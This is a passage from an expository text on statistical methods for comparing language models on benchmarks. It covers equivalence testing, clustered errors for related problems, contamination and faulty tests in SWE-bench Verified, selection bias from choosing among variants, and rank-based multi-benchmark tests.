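Using a margin still requires choosing whether the conclusion is about the benchmark's own problems or about new ones. Ortin's interval for the gap between Gemini and Qwen-Coder on the 164 HumanEval problems was 10.3 to 11.6 points, which is entirely above a margin of 10 points. The estimated interval for new problems, about 6 to 16 points, is entirely above a margin of 5 but not of 10.

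The standard test of equivalence is a pair of one-sided tests (TOST). One is used to rule out that A is better than B by the margin or more, and the other to rule out that A is worse by the margin or more. If both are significant at the 5% level, the models count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions. In the earlier example of 500 problems, where A led by 3 points, the 90% interval is about 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the models would not count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points.

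An evaluator could pass the equivalence test by choosing a margin of 6 after seeing that interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin its results would satisfy, but only as a limit on how large the effect could be, not as proof of equivalence.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin of an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzle. Four of 12 models showed a significant gap between the languages, but none of these gaps exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. That margin matches the tolerance the benchmark allows in its difficulty levels, but it would be too wide for someone who cares about a 4-point loss in Korean.

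*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight leading models using a margin of 5 points, chosen because the next group is 30 to 48 points behind. It also repeats the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points, which is good practice. But the distance to weaker models is a poor reason for a 5-point margin when someone is choosing among the top eight and may well care about a 4-point difference. *The Deterministic Horizon* notes a related limitation of its own result, which is that its 5-point margin is as large as one of the effects it was trying to rule out.

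Claims of equivalence are common for compressed models, which developers shrink to make them cheaper to run. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) checked 16 such claims and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance. None came with released problem-by-problem results for the tasks in question either, so readers could not run the test themselves.

For a paired test with margin m, Singh calculates the number of problems as

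n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p_d/m²

where p_d is the share of problems on which one model passes and the other fails. Compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 14% of MMLU questions, which gives 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points. Singh intends this to give 80% power when the models are truly equal, but it gives only 60%, because the estimate can miss the margin on either side. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the number to about 3,000. Singh's figure is right for the one-sided question of whether the compressed model is at most 2 points worse. If the true gap were 1 point, the equivalence test would need about 8,700 questions.

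Two models with equivalent scores can still solve different problems. Singh compared two compression methods on 1,000 school mathematics problems, using five random samples of calibration data. The average scores were 0.58 points apart, but the models disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different problems right. A team whose software depends on a model's answers to particular inputs would need to check this disagreement as well as the score.

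## Test problems that are related, leaked or reused

Every interval for new problems so far has assumed that a benchmark's problems are independent draws and that neither the models nor their developers have seen them before. But many benchmarks include several questions about the same text or take their bugs from a few software projects, and most have been public for years.

### Problems that share a source

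A model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so its results on those questions are correlated, like repeated attempts at one problem.

A clustered standard error allows for this. The evaluator subtracts the model's average score from its result on each problem, adds up these deviations within each group, and squares the group totals:

clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared group totals) / N

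Suppose a model answers 12 questions, three on each of four passages, and gets six right. Each right answer deviates from the average by +0.5 and each wrong one by −0.5.

| Passage | Right answers | Group total | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | −1.5 | 2.25 |

The squares add up to 5, so the clustered standard error is √5/12, or 19 points. Treating each question as its own group gives √3/12, or 14 points. With only four groups, even 19 is too low. Averaging the questions on each passage and taking the ordinary standard error of the four averages gives about 22 points, because that calculation divides by one less than the number of groups. With hundreds of passages, this method and the clustered standard error agree.

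Miller compared the two standard errors on real results from Anthropic's models. The last column below divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
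| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has only three or four, which explains part of the difference between them. MGSM repeats each problem in ten languages, and a model that can solve a problem in one language can often solve it in another.

The correction can change whether a difference is significant. In Miller's fictional comparison, Dreadnought leads Galleon by 2.7 points on MGSM. With ordinary standard errors of 0.9 points for each model, that lead is significant even without pairing. When Miller applies the clustered formula to the paired differences, the standard error is 1.7 points and the lead is no longer significant, because the interval runs from a 6.1-point lead for Dreadnought to a 0.7-point lead for Galleon.

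Clustered methods need a fair number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing details such as names and numbers. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set had ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide for both, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. A bootstrap that redrew whole templates raised this to 85%, still well below 95%.

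Ten templates give little information about how much templates vary. Qiu therefore estimates the intraclass correlation from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This correction brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for average scores on the sets with few sources. It failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage fell as low as 76%.

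Evaluators also have to choose the right groups. Qiu clustered MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty level. The design effect predicted the extra variation fairly well, but this does not establish that problems in a cluster share a source, because the extra variation disappeared when every draw kept the same mix of subjects and levels. If a new version of the benchmark would have the same mix of subjects, subject is not a source of sampling error and an evaluator should not cluster by it.

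### The twelve repositories of SWE-bench Verified

All 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python repositories, each holding the code and history of a software project. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 231 of the problems come from Django, 75 from SymPy, 44 from Sphinx, 34 from Matplotlib and 32 from scikit-learn. The other seven repositories supply the remaining 84, including one from Flask.

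For groups of unequal size, the design effect is

1 + intraclass correlation × (Σm²/N − 1)

where m is the number of problems in each group. For SWE-bench Verified, Σm²/N is 129, which means that the average problem shares its repository with 128 others. A weak correlation therefore matters a great deal. Qiu estimated it from the public results of 129 systems and found a median of 0.034, far below the 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic templates. The design effect is then 1 + 0.034 × 128, or about 5.4, and the 500 problems provide as much information as about 93 independent ones. With the middle half of Qiu's estimates, the range is about 70 to 120. For a model that scores 75%, the margin of error grows from ±3.8 to about ±8.8 points.

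This larger margin applies to a claim about bugs in other Python repositories. The ordinary margin is about right for a claim about new bugs in the same 12 repositories, in the same proportions, because the repositories are then fixed. Anyone making a claim about "new problems" therefore needs to specify whether they come from known sources or new ones. Few people who cite a SWE-bench score are interested in Django or the other 11 repositories in particular, so the larger margin is usually the relevant one.

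The figure of 93 is rough because it depends on how much repositories vary, which is estimated from only 12 of them. It also applies to the score of a single model. Qiu found that the median correlation fell to 0.012 after accounting for the difficulty of each task, so scores differ between repositories largely because some have harder bugs. A paired comparison should cancel much of that effect, but Qiu did not measure the correlation for differences between models.

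### How METR resamples its tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, accounts for related tasks when it estimates models' time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) calculated the uncertainty in this estimate with a three-level bootstrap. Each of 10,000 repetitions resamples task families (groups of similar tasks), then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks.

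METR is right to redraw families before tasks, because redrawing single tasks would treat 20 similar tasks as 20 separate pieces of evidence. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the current suite as 228 tasks in 79 families, with up to 20 tasks in a family. METR also gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family with one task, not 16 times.

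METR (2026) says in a research note that the resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical model. Redrawing at all three levels probably makes the intervals slightly too wide, for the same reason as in Zhou and colleagues' two-level bootstrap.

METR resamples each model separately, so its intervals are not designed for comparing two models. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are highly correlated across models, since an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon. They are therefore more confident in the trend over time than in any one model's horizon. An analyst comparing two models would have to use the same resampled task families for both.

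### What population a benchmark represents

Clustering corrects for how problems are grouped, but it still treats the groups as a random sample from some population, and developers almost never choose them at random.

Convenience shaped the selection of problems in SWE-bench Verified, as *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes. A problem could enter only if the project had accepted a fix that also changed the project's tests. Human reviewers then removed more than two-thirds of the candidates, including those with unclear descriptions. Of the remaining problems, 87% are bug fixes, about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and half date from 2020 or earlier. They represent small, clearly described bugs in popular open-source Python projects, which are a narrow part of software engineering.

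Zhou and colleagues used the newest LeetCode problems, which models were less likely to have seen. This also changed the population of problems, tying the results to what one website published in one period.

Selecting problems by difficulty can favour one model over another. Kwa and colleagues note that some benchmark developers keep only the problems that the best current models fail. Suppose models X and Y each solve half of all problems. They both solve the same 40%, both fail another 40%, and each solves 10% that the other fails. If a developer keeps only the problems that X fails, Y will score 20% and X 0%, although they are equally good. A paired test would find this gap highly significant.

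### Whether to aim at new problems at all

An interval for new problems arguably has no literal meaning if nobody drew the problems at random. Miller's super-population is hypothetical, and Nguyen and Fithian describe tasks only as "thought to be sampled" from a relevant distribution. The interval for a fixed benchmark requires fewer assumptions because the model draws its answers at random.

But few readers are interested only in the fixed benchmark, and the choice of problems still causes uncertainty even when the interval leaves it out.

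A sensible compromise is to report the new-problem interval as the uncertainty that would remain if the benchmark were a random sample of the kind of problem it contains. The interval does not include error from biased selection. It can also be somewhat too wide if the developer deliberately balanced the topics. Qiu found a small effect of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, where taking five tasks from each of eight repositories gave slightly steadier scores than taking 40 tasks at random.

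The objection is decisive when a claim covers a much broader population than the one the test problems came from. A standard error calculated from 12 open-source repositories does not measure the uncertainty about results on a company's private code, so a claim about private code has to be supported by tests on private code.

### Leaked problems

Contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their answers in a model's training data, is a bias. If exposure raises model A's score by c_A and model B's by c_B, then on average

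observed gap = true gap + (c_A − c_B)

Pairing removes the bias only if the two models gain equally. Otherwise, adding problems and runs makes the result more misleading, because it narrows the interval around the wrong value.

In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure to test answers by training models on some of them. Each of the 2,048 sets of small programming tasks required the model to choose one of four values to complete a program. Nothing in the task revealed the right value, so a model that had not seen the answer could only guess. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of added weights), one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Every task therefore had one result with exposure and one without.

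| Tasks | Mistral 7B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, unexposed | 24.8% | 25.0% | 0.2 points |
| SQL, exposed | 28.1% | 35.7% | 7.6 points |
| Python, unexposed | 24.7% | 25.0% | 0.3 points |
| Python, exposed | 31.9% | 29.2% | −2.6 points |

Exposure to leaked information raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points. Both models received the same information but gained unequally from it, with Gemma taking a large lead on SQL, a database language, and Mistral taking a lead on Python. Some of this difference may come from temperature and adapter strength, which varied between the experiment's conditions. The tasks were also artificial, and training repeated each leaked fact many times, so these figures do not estimate the effect of leaks on any real benchmark.

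Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for contamination in 47 public models on four benchmarks. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases, because a model that has memorised a question should do worse when the wording changes. Paraphrasing can also make questions harder for all models. On HellaSwag, a passage-completion benchmark, even clean models lost about 21 points, so they subtracted a clean reference model's drop from each model's drop.

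They first tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The corrected effect averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions, while models trained only on legitimate data showed no effect. Among the public models, the median effect was zero and the 95th percentile was 3.5 points. The largest effect was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models' rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

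This is good evidence that contamination did not greatly change the ranking of these models, which are mostly from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation. It is weaker evidence for comparisons between two closely matched models. The 47 models differ so much in ability that a few points hardly affect their overall order, but 3.5 points could create or hide many of the gaps that developers announce.

Paraphrases can also miss contamination. In the LeakScale experiment, exposure raised scores by an average of 6.3 points on both the original tasks and the paraphrased ones. Xiao and Cheng repeated their ranking with newly written questions, which do not have this weakness, and the correlation was 0.972. They attribute the lower figure to the extra noise from using different questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) reports that contamination-related gains are widespread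 but vary between models, so similar scores may not be equally trustworthy.

### Choosing the best of 20 variants

A benchmark can mislead even if no model has trained on it. Suppose a developer makes 20 variants of a model, runs each once on the same 500 problems, and keeps the one with the highest score. All 20 have a true score of 60%, and their run scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' agent experiments. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen variant will score about 62.8%.

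The developer then compares the winner with an equally good older model that was also run once. A test that does not account for the selection will show a significant improvement about 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a variant chosen in advance.

The bias grows slowly as the number of variants increases. With 200 variants, the winner would score about 64.1%. Shrinking the benchmark increases the bias faster, because scores on fewer problems are noisier.

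Rerunning the winner exposes most of this luck, but perhaps not all. Variants with equal overall ability may still differ in which problems they solve, and selection favours the variant that happens to suit these 500. If the between-problem variance of the difference between any two variants is 0.05, the value used earlier for two agents, the winner's expected advantage is about 3.1 points. It would fall to about 0.6 points in reruns on the same problems and to zero on new problems.

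Running every variant many times before choosing removes the luck in the attempts, which reduces the bias for new problems to about 1.3 points. The developer can remove the bias entirely only by choosing the winner on one set of problems and measuring its score on another.

Repeated cycles of testing and adjustment can inflate a score more than a single choice of the best result. If a developer submits 101 sets of random guesses to a true/false test with 500 questions, the best set will score about 56%. If the developer then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and submits the majority answer to each question, the combined set will score about 64%, without any knowledge of the subject. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards in 2015. Ordinary development is less deliberate, but the developer still learns a little about the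 test set from each score.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues analysed the general problem of reusing a test set and proposed a way to limit it. A program keeps the test set hidden and compares each model's test score with its training score. If the two are close, it reports only the training score. Otherwise it reports the test score with random noise added. This lets the developer evaluate many more models before the test set becomes unreliable.

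Evidence from reused benchmarks is more reassuring than the theory. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one benchmark and by 11 to 14 on the other, but the models' order changed little, and improvements on the old images corresponded to larger improvements on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was not the main cause of the drop.

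The effect of reuse is harder to measure directly for language models, because a drop in scores on new questions could come from either reuse or contamination. Xiao and Cheng found a correlation of 0.972 with newly written questions, which limits how much reuse and contamination together could have affected their ranking. The correlation does not show how much a developer gains by choosing among variants before release, because measuring that would require the scores of the discarded variants.

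### Faulty tests and the case of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had created the benchmark in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from an older one. By February 2026 the best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to models' exposure to the problems during training.

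For the tests, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation. In one from Pylint, a tool that checks code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name fails.
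- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for. One SymPy problem describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. A model that failed only these would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, after reviewing 40 problems that all five leading systems failed.

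A model that has memorized the original fix can pass such tests anyway. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the Django version that had introduced it. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, which is more than most gaps between leading models.

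OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from the problem's ID alone.

These examples show that models from all three companies had seen benchmark problems, but not how much this raised any model's score. GPT-5 could see the original fixes, so it could have given hints, although OpenAI used a second model to check for this. OpenAI also says that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but it published no figures. Its conclusion that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect real ability therefore goes further than its published evidence. The case for retiring the benchmark is still strong, because most of the problems left to solve were ones on which the tests reward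 memory.

Tests can also be too weak. Yu and colleagues used language models to write stricter tests for half of the 500 problems, then rechecked 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests, all produced by the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.8% of these fixes. One Django problem requires converting a password to text before using it. The original test passed 25 fixes that left out this step because it only tried passwords that were already text.

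The weak tests inflated some agents' scores more than others. Under stricter tests, the leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and the runner-up's from 77.4% to 65.4%, so a 1.4-point lead became a 3.2-point deficit. Stricter tests written by language models can also reject valid fixes, though Yu and colleagues added a step to remove tests that depended on a particular solution.

Faulty problems matter most when scores are near the maximum. A second METR note (2026), on the limitations of time horizons, gives the example of a benchmark whose broken tasks cap every score at 98%. The benchmark's data would imply that no model can do tasks with 99% reliability, however short the tasks are.

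### Private, refreshed and dated test sets

One way to limit contamination is to keep test problems private. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, as in its GDPval benchmark, and about 85% of METR's tasks are private. To check whether the public tasks inflated its results, METR repeated the analysis without them. The 50% time horizon changed by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven.

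That looks like contamination, but the evidence is ambiguous. Most of the drop came from five public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the model also does well on other tasks of the same type. METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Private problems have drawbacks. Outsiders can't inspect the tests, and researchers were able to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it was public. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the problems to its provider. Keeping the problems private also doesn't stop a developer who owns the test set from using it to select among model variants.

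Another remedy is to replace the problems regularly, as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do. This limits leakage and reuse, but old and new results are no longer paired by problem. Suppose one model scored 60% on 300 problems in March and another scores 64% on 300 different problems in June. Even if the two sets are equally difficult, the margin of error for the 4-point gap is ±7.8 points. If the June set is easier, the gap is also biased. Rerunning the first model on the June problems restores the pairing and removes this bias, but it is possible only if the provider still offers that model.

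When test problems have publication dates, an evaluator can use only those published after both models' training data ends. Both models then answer the same unseen problems, so paired tests can still be used. The evaluator has to trust the developers' stated training cutoff dates, and the set of usable problems shrinks with every newer model.

Comparing a model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff date is much less reliable, because the newer problems may be harder or easier. Comparing older and newer models is no better. Xiao and Cheng tried to estimate contamination by comparing models that could have seen a benchmark with models that could not. For nine of 11 benchmarks, one set of 12 models had no clearly unexposed model. In a larger set, the unexposed models were so much weaker that the estimated effect on GSM8K changed sign depending on how the researchers weighted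 the questions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as an interim replacement. OpenAI's probing found fewer and milder signs of exposure in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But when Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 of its problems, which are newer and harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, they found weak tests about as often.

Scores on the same benchmark can stop being comparable even when its problems do not change. Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", uses 484 of the 500 problems because the others do not run reliably on its systems. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 problems, and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489. Epoch AI also upgraded its testing setup in February 2026, which raised scores so much that its main graph now leaves out all earlier results.

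Benchmark developers can keep scores comparable across versions by carrying some problems over from each version to the next and using them to adjust for changes in difficulty. These problems have to stay secret, because if newer models have trained on them, the adjustment will make the new version look harder than it is and overstate the newer models' progress.

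## Comparing many models over many benchmarks

Developers usually announce a new model with a table comparing its scores on many benchmarks with those of several rivals. An evaluator can analyse each benchmark separately, but most readers want to know which model is better overall. Machine learning researchers faced the same question earlier when they compared classifiers (programs that assign items to categories), often on dozens of small datasets.

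### One observation per dataset

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) proposed a procedure that researchers still use widely. It treats each dataset as one observation, so the sample size is the number of datasets, whether each holds 100 items or 100,000. The conclusion is about how the models would compare on other datasets of the same kind, which is broader than how they would compare on new problems.

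For two models, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the differences between their scores. In one example, a program that builds decision trees ran on 14 datasets, with and without tuning of one setting. The ranks in favour of tuning added up to 93 and those against it to 12. The difference is significant, because with 14 datasets the smaller sum only has to be 21 or less. A paired t-test would be riskier, because a few unusual datasets can distort it and 14 differences are too few to check whether they are roughly normal.

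Demšar objects to counting only the datasets on which one model is significantly better, as some researchers do, because this discards evidence. If model A beat model B on all 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin, luck could explain any one of the wins but not all of them.

For more than two models, the procedure starts with the Friedman test. The evaluator ranks the models on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and averages each model's ranks. The test checks whether these mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, Nemenyi's test gives the critical difference, which is how far apart two mean ranks must be:

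critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

Here k is the number of models, N is the number of datasets, and q comes from a table and grows with k. Suppose five models have these mean ranks over ten benchmarks:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

The Friedman test gives a p-value of about 0.003. For five models q is 2.728, so the critical difference is 2.728 × √(30/60), or 1.93. A and B are therefore significantly better than E, and no other difference is significant. Demšar would say only that the data are insufficient to place C and D in the leading or the trailing group. Demšar calls it nonsense to say that they belong to both, since a model cannot come from two populations.

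Nemenyi's test needs many benchmarks to distinguish models with adjacent ranks. If model A ranked exactly one place ahead of model B on every benchmark, their mean ranks would differ by 1. With five models in the comparison, that difference becomes significant only with at least 38 benchmarks. With 16 models, it would take more than 530.

### What five benchmarks can show

A Wilcoxon test on A and B alone needs far fewer benchmarks, but five are still too few to reach a p-value of 0.05, even if A leads by 30 points on all of them. If neither model is better, each benchmark is equally likely to favour either one, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of wins. The two most extreme are five wins for A and five for B, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

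Demšar's table for the simpler sign test, which only counts wins, wrongly lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level, although the exact two-sided p-value is again 0.0625. It also lists 11 wins out of 14 as significant, although the exact p-value is 0.057.

If one model beats another on every benchmark, the p-value can be 0.031 with six benchmarks and 0.002 with ten. An evaluator who compares every pair of five models and divides the 5% threshold by the ten pairs needs at least nine benchmarks for any difference to be significant. With 16 models, the same correction requires at least 13 benchmarks.

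An evaluator with only a few benchmarks can still make a narrower claim that covers just those benchmarks. Suppose model A leads model B by 3 points on each of five benchmarks, with a standard error of 2 points on each lead from a paired analysis of the problems. The average lead is 3 points with a standard error of 2/√5, or about 0.9 points, which is highly significant. A Wilcoxon test on the same five leads gives a p-value of 0.0625. The standard error of the average measures how much the lead might change with new problems for these five benchmarks. The Wilcoxon test treats each benchmark as one observation in order to generalize to other benchmarks, and five observations are very little evidence for that.

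### Benchmarks that overlap

Demšar assumes that the datasets are independent. If model A beats model B on five benchmarks and an evaluator enters each benchmark twice, the Wilcoxon p-value falls from 0.0625 to 0.002, although the duplicates add no information. Real benchmarks can also overlap. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, so using both would count some problems twice.

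In Demšar's setting, an algorithm trains a separate classifier on each dataset. A language model is instead trained once and then tested on every benchmark, so luck in that training run can affect all its scores together.

Scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard, using the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all of them. The rank correlation between two benchmarks averaged 0.79 and was positive for every pair. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and attributed 75% of the variance in their scores to a single factor.

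Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, because models released years apart differ on almost every task, as Epoch AI points out. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Zhu also cites *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), in which adjusting for model scale lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Correlations among current models of similar ability may be lower still. Particular pairs of benchmarks can also correlate weakly. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, though some correlations in that study are based on as few as five models.

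These figures do not directly measure how badly benchmarks violate Demšar's assumption. If A is generally better than B, it will win on most benchmarks, which is the effect the test is meant to detect. The violation comes from strengths that help a model on a group of benchmarks but not on the rest. If A is unusually good at mathematics, for instance, five mathematics benchmarks will all favour it, and together they provide little more evidence about overall ability than one.

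Epoch AI's results suggest such shared strengths, with a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A cautious evaluator would first average the scores within each benchmark family, as with problems that share a source. Ten benchmarks in four families then give four observations, and the smallest possible Wilcoxon p-value is 0.125.

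### Groups that do not overlap

Researchers in defect prediction, who build models to predict which parts of a program contain bugs, often use the Scott-Knott test instead of Nemenyi's. It sorts the models by average score, finds the split that best separates them into two groups, and tests whether the groups differ. If they do, it repeats the process within each group, so every model ends up in exactly one group.

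With enough data, the Scott-Knott test can separate models whose scores hardly differ. The Scott-Knott Effect Size Difference (ESD) test therefore merges groups when the difference between them is negligible, which its developers define as less than 0.2 standard deviations. Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Automated Parameter Optimization on Defect Prediction Models*, preferred the ESD test to Nemenyi's test because it produces groups that do not overlap.

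The original Scott-Knott test assumes normally distributed data, so the first version of the ESD test replaced each score x with ln(x + 1) to reduce skew. Herbold (2017), in *Comments on ScottKnottESD*, objected that this does not necessarily make the data meet the test's assumptions and may cause new problems. The objection is well founded for benchmark scores, because a logarithm shortens a long tail of high values, but scores near 100% usually have a long tail of low values, which it lengthens.

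In response to the criticism, the developers removed the transformation in version 1.2 of their software (*klainfo/ScottKnottESD*, 2017), as Herbold had suggested, and added a function that checks the assumptions. According to the software's documentation, *The ScottKnott Effect Size Difference (ESD) test*, version 2 merges models with negligible differences before it forms the groups. A development version compares medians and does not assume normally distributed data.

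Suppose three language models score 60%, 62% and 64%, and a gap must exceed 3 points to be significant. Only the first and last differ significantly, so any division into separate groups either splits two models that don't differ significantly or joins two that do. The Nemenyi test's overlapping groups are harder to read, but they show this uncertainty.

The limit of 0.2 standard deviations also depends on the unit of comparison, as other standardised effect sizes do. The test could put two models in the same group when it compares single attempts but in different groups when it compares whole runs.

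### How a third model can change the verdict

Nemenyi's test compares mean ranks, and a model's rank depends on every other model in the study. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example with two models, A and B, and 20 datasets. A scores 50 and B scores 80 on the first ten datasets, and the scores are reversed on the other ten. The two models have equal averages and each wins on half the datasets, so any sensible test of the two gives a p-value of 1.

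Benavoli and colleagues then add three models. On the first ten datasets, all three finish between A and B, so A and B are four places apart. On the other ten, two of the new models beat both A and B and the third loses to both, so A and B are only one place apart. The mean ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5, slightly more than the critical difference of 1.4. By this test, B is now significantly better than A, although neither model's scores have changed.

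Adding models to a comparison can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 datasets, a sign test detected in 94% of runs that B was better than A. With three much stronger models added, the mean-rank test detected this in only 4.6% of runs. The added models did not change the distance between A and B, but they raised the critical difference, which grows with the number of models.

The effect also appears in real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared the same two classifiers on 54 datasets ten times, each time adding a different pair from five other classifiers. The difference between the original two was significant in seven of the ten comparisons, while a Wilcoxon test on those two alone gave a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which pair was added.

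A developer could exploit this by entering weaker versions of its own model. Suppose a model and its rival each win on ten of 20 benchmarks, and the developer adds three weaker versions that always finish just behind the main model. The main model ranks second on the ten benchmarks it loses, while the rival ranks fifth on the ten it loses. Their mean ranks are therefore 1.5 and 3.0. This gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference of 1.36, so the main model counts as significantly better.

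Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of models with a Wilcoxon or sign test, corrected for the number of pairs. This is the better choice for language models because the result for any two models depends only on their own scores and the size of the correction.

### The probability of practical equivalence

Demšar later co-authored *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), which argues that researchers should abandon significance tests in favour of Bayesian analysis. The paper defines a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For classifiers, it sets this range at 1 percentage point in either direction.

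Their Bayesian version of the signed-rank test draws random weights for the datasets 150,000 times. For each draw, it takes every pair of datasets and checks whether the average of the two differences favours A, favours B or lies inside the region. The outcome with the largest total weight wins the draw. The reported probability of an outcome is the share of draws that it wins. Four of the comparisons over 54 datasets show what this adds:

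| Classifiers | Wilcoxon p-value | Probability of equivalence | Probability that the second is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| J48 and J48 grafted | below 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Naive Bayes and J48 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Naive Bayes and AODE | below 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The first pair differs significantly but by too little to matter. The second and third pairs both have large p-values, but there is good evidence that the second pair is equivalent, while the evidence on the third is inconclusive. The results depend little on the prior, which adds one imaginary dataset with half the weight of a real one. When that dataset was moved from one extreme to the other, the 0.90 result stayed between 0.89 and 0.90.

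The choice of region matters much more. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) acknowledges that no limits are uniquely correct and that the analyst must set them from experience.

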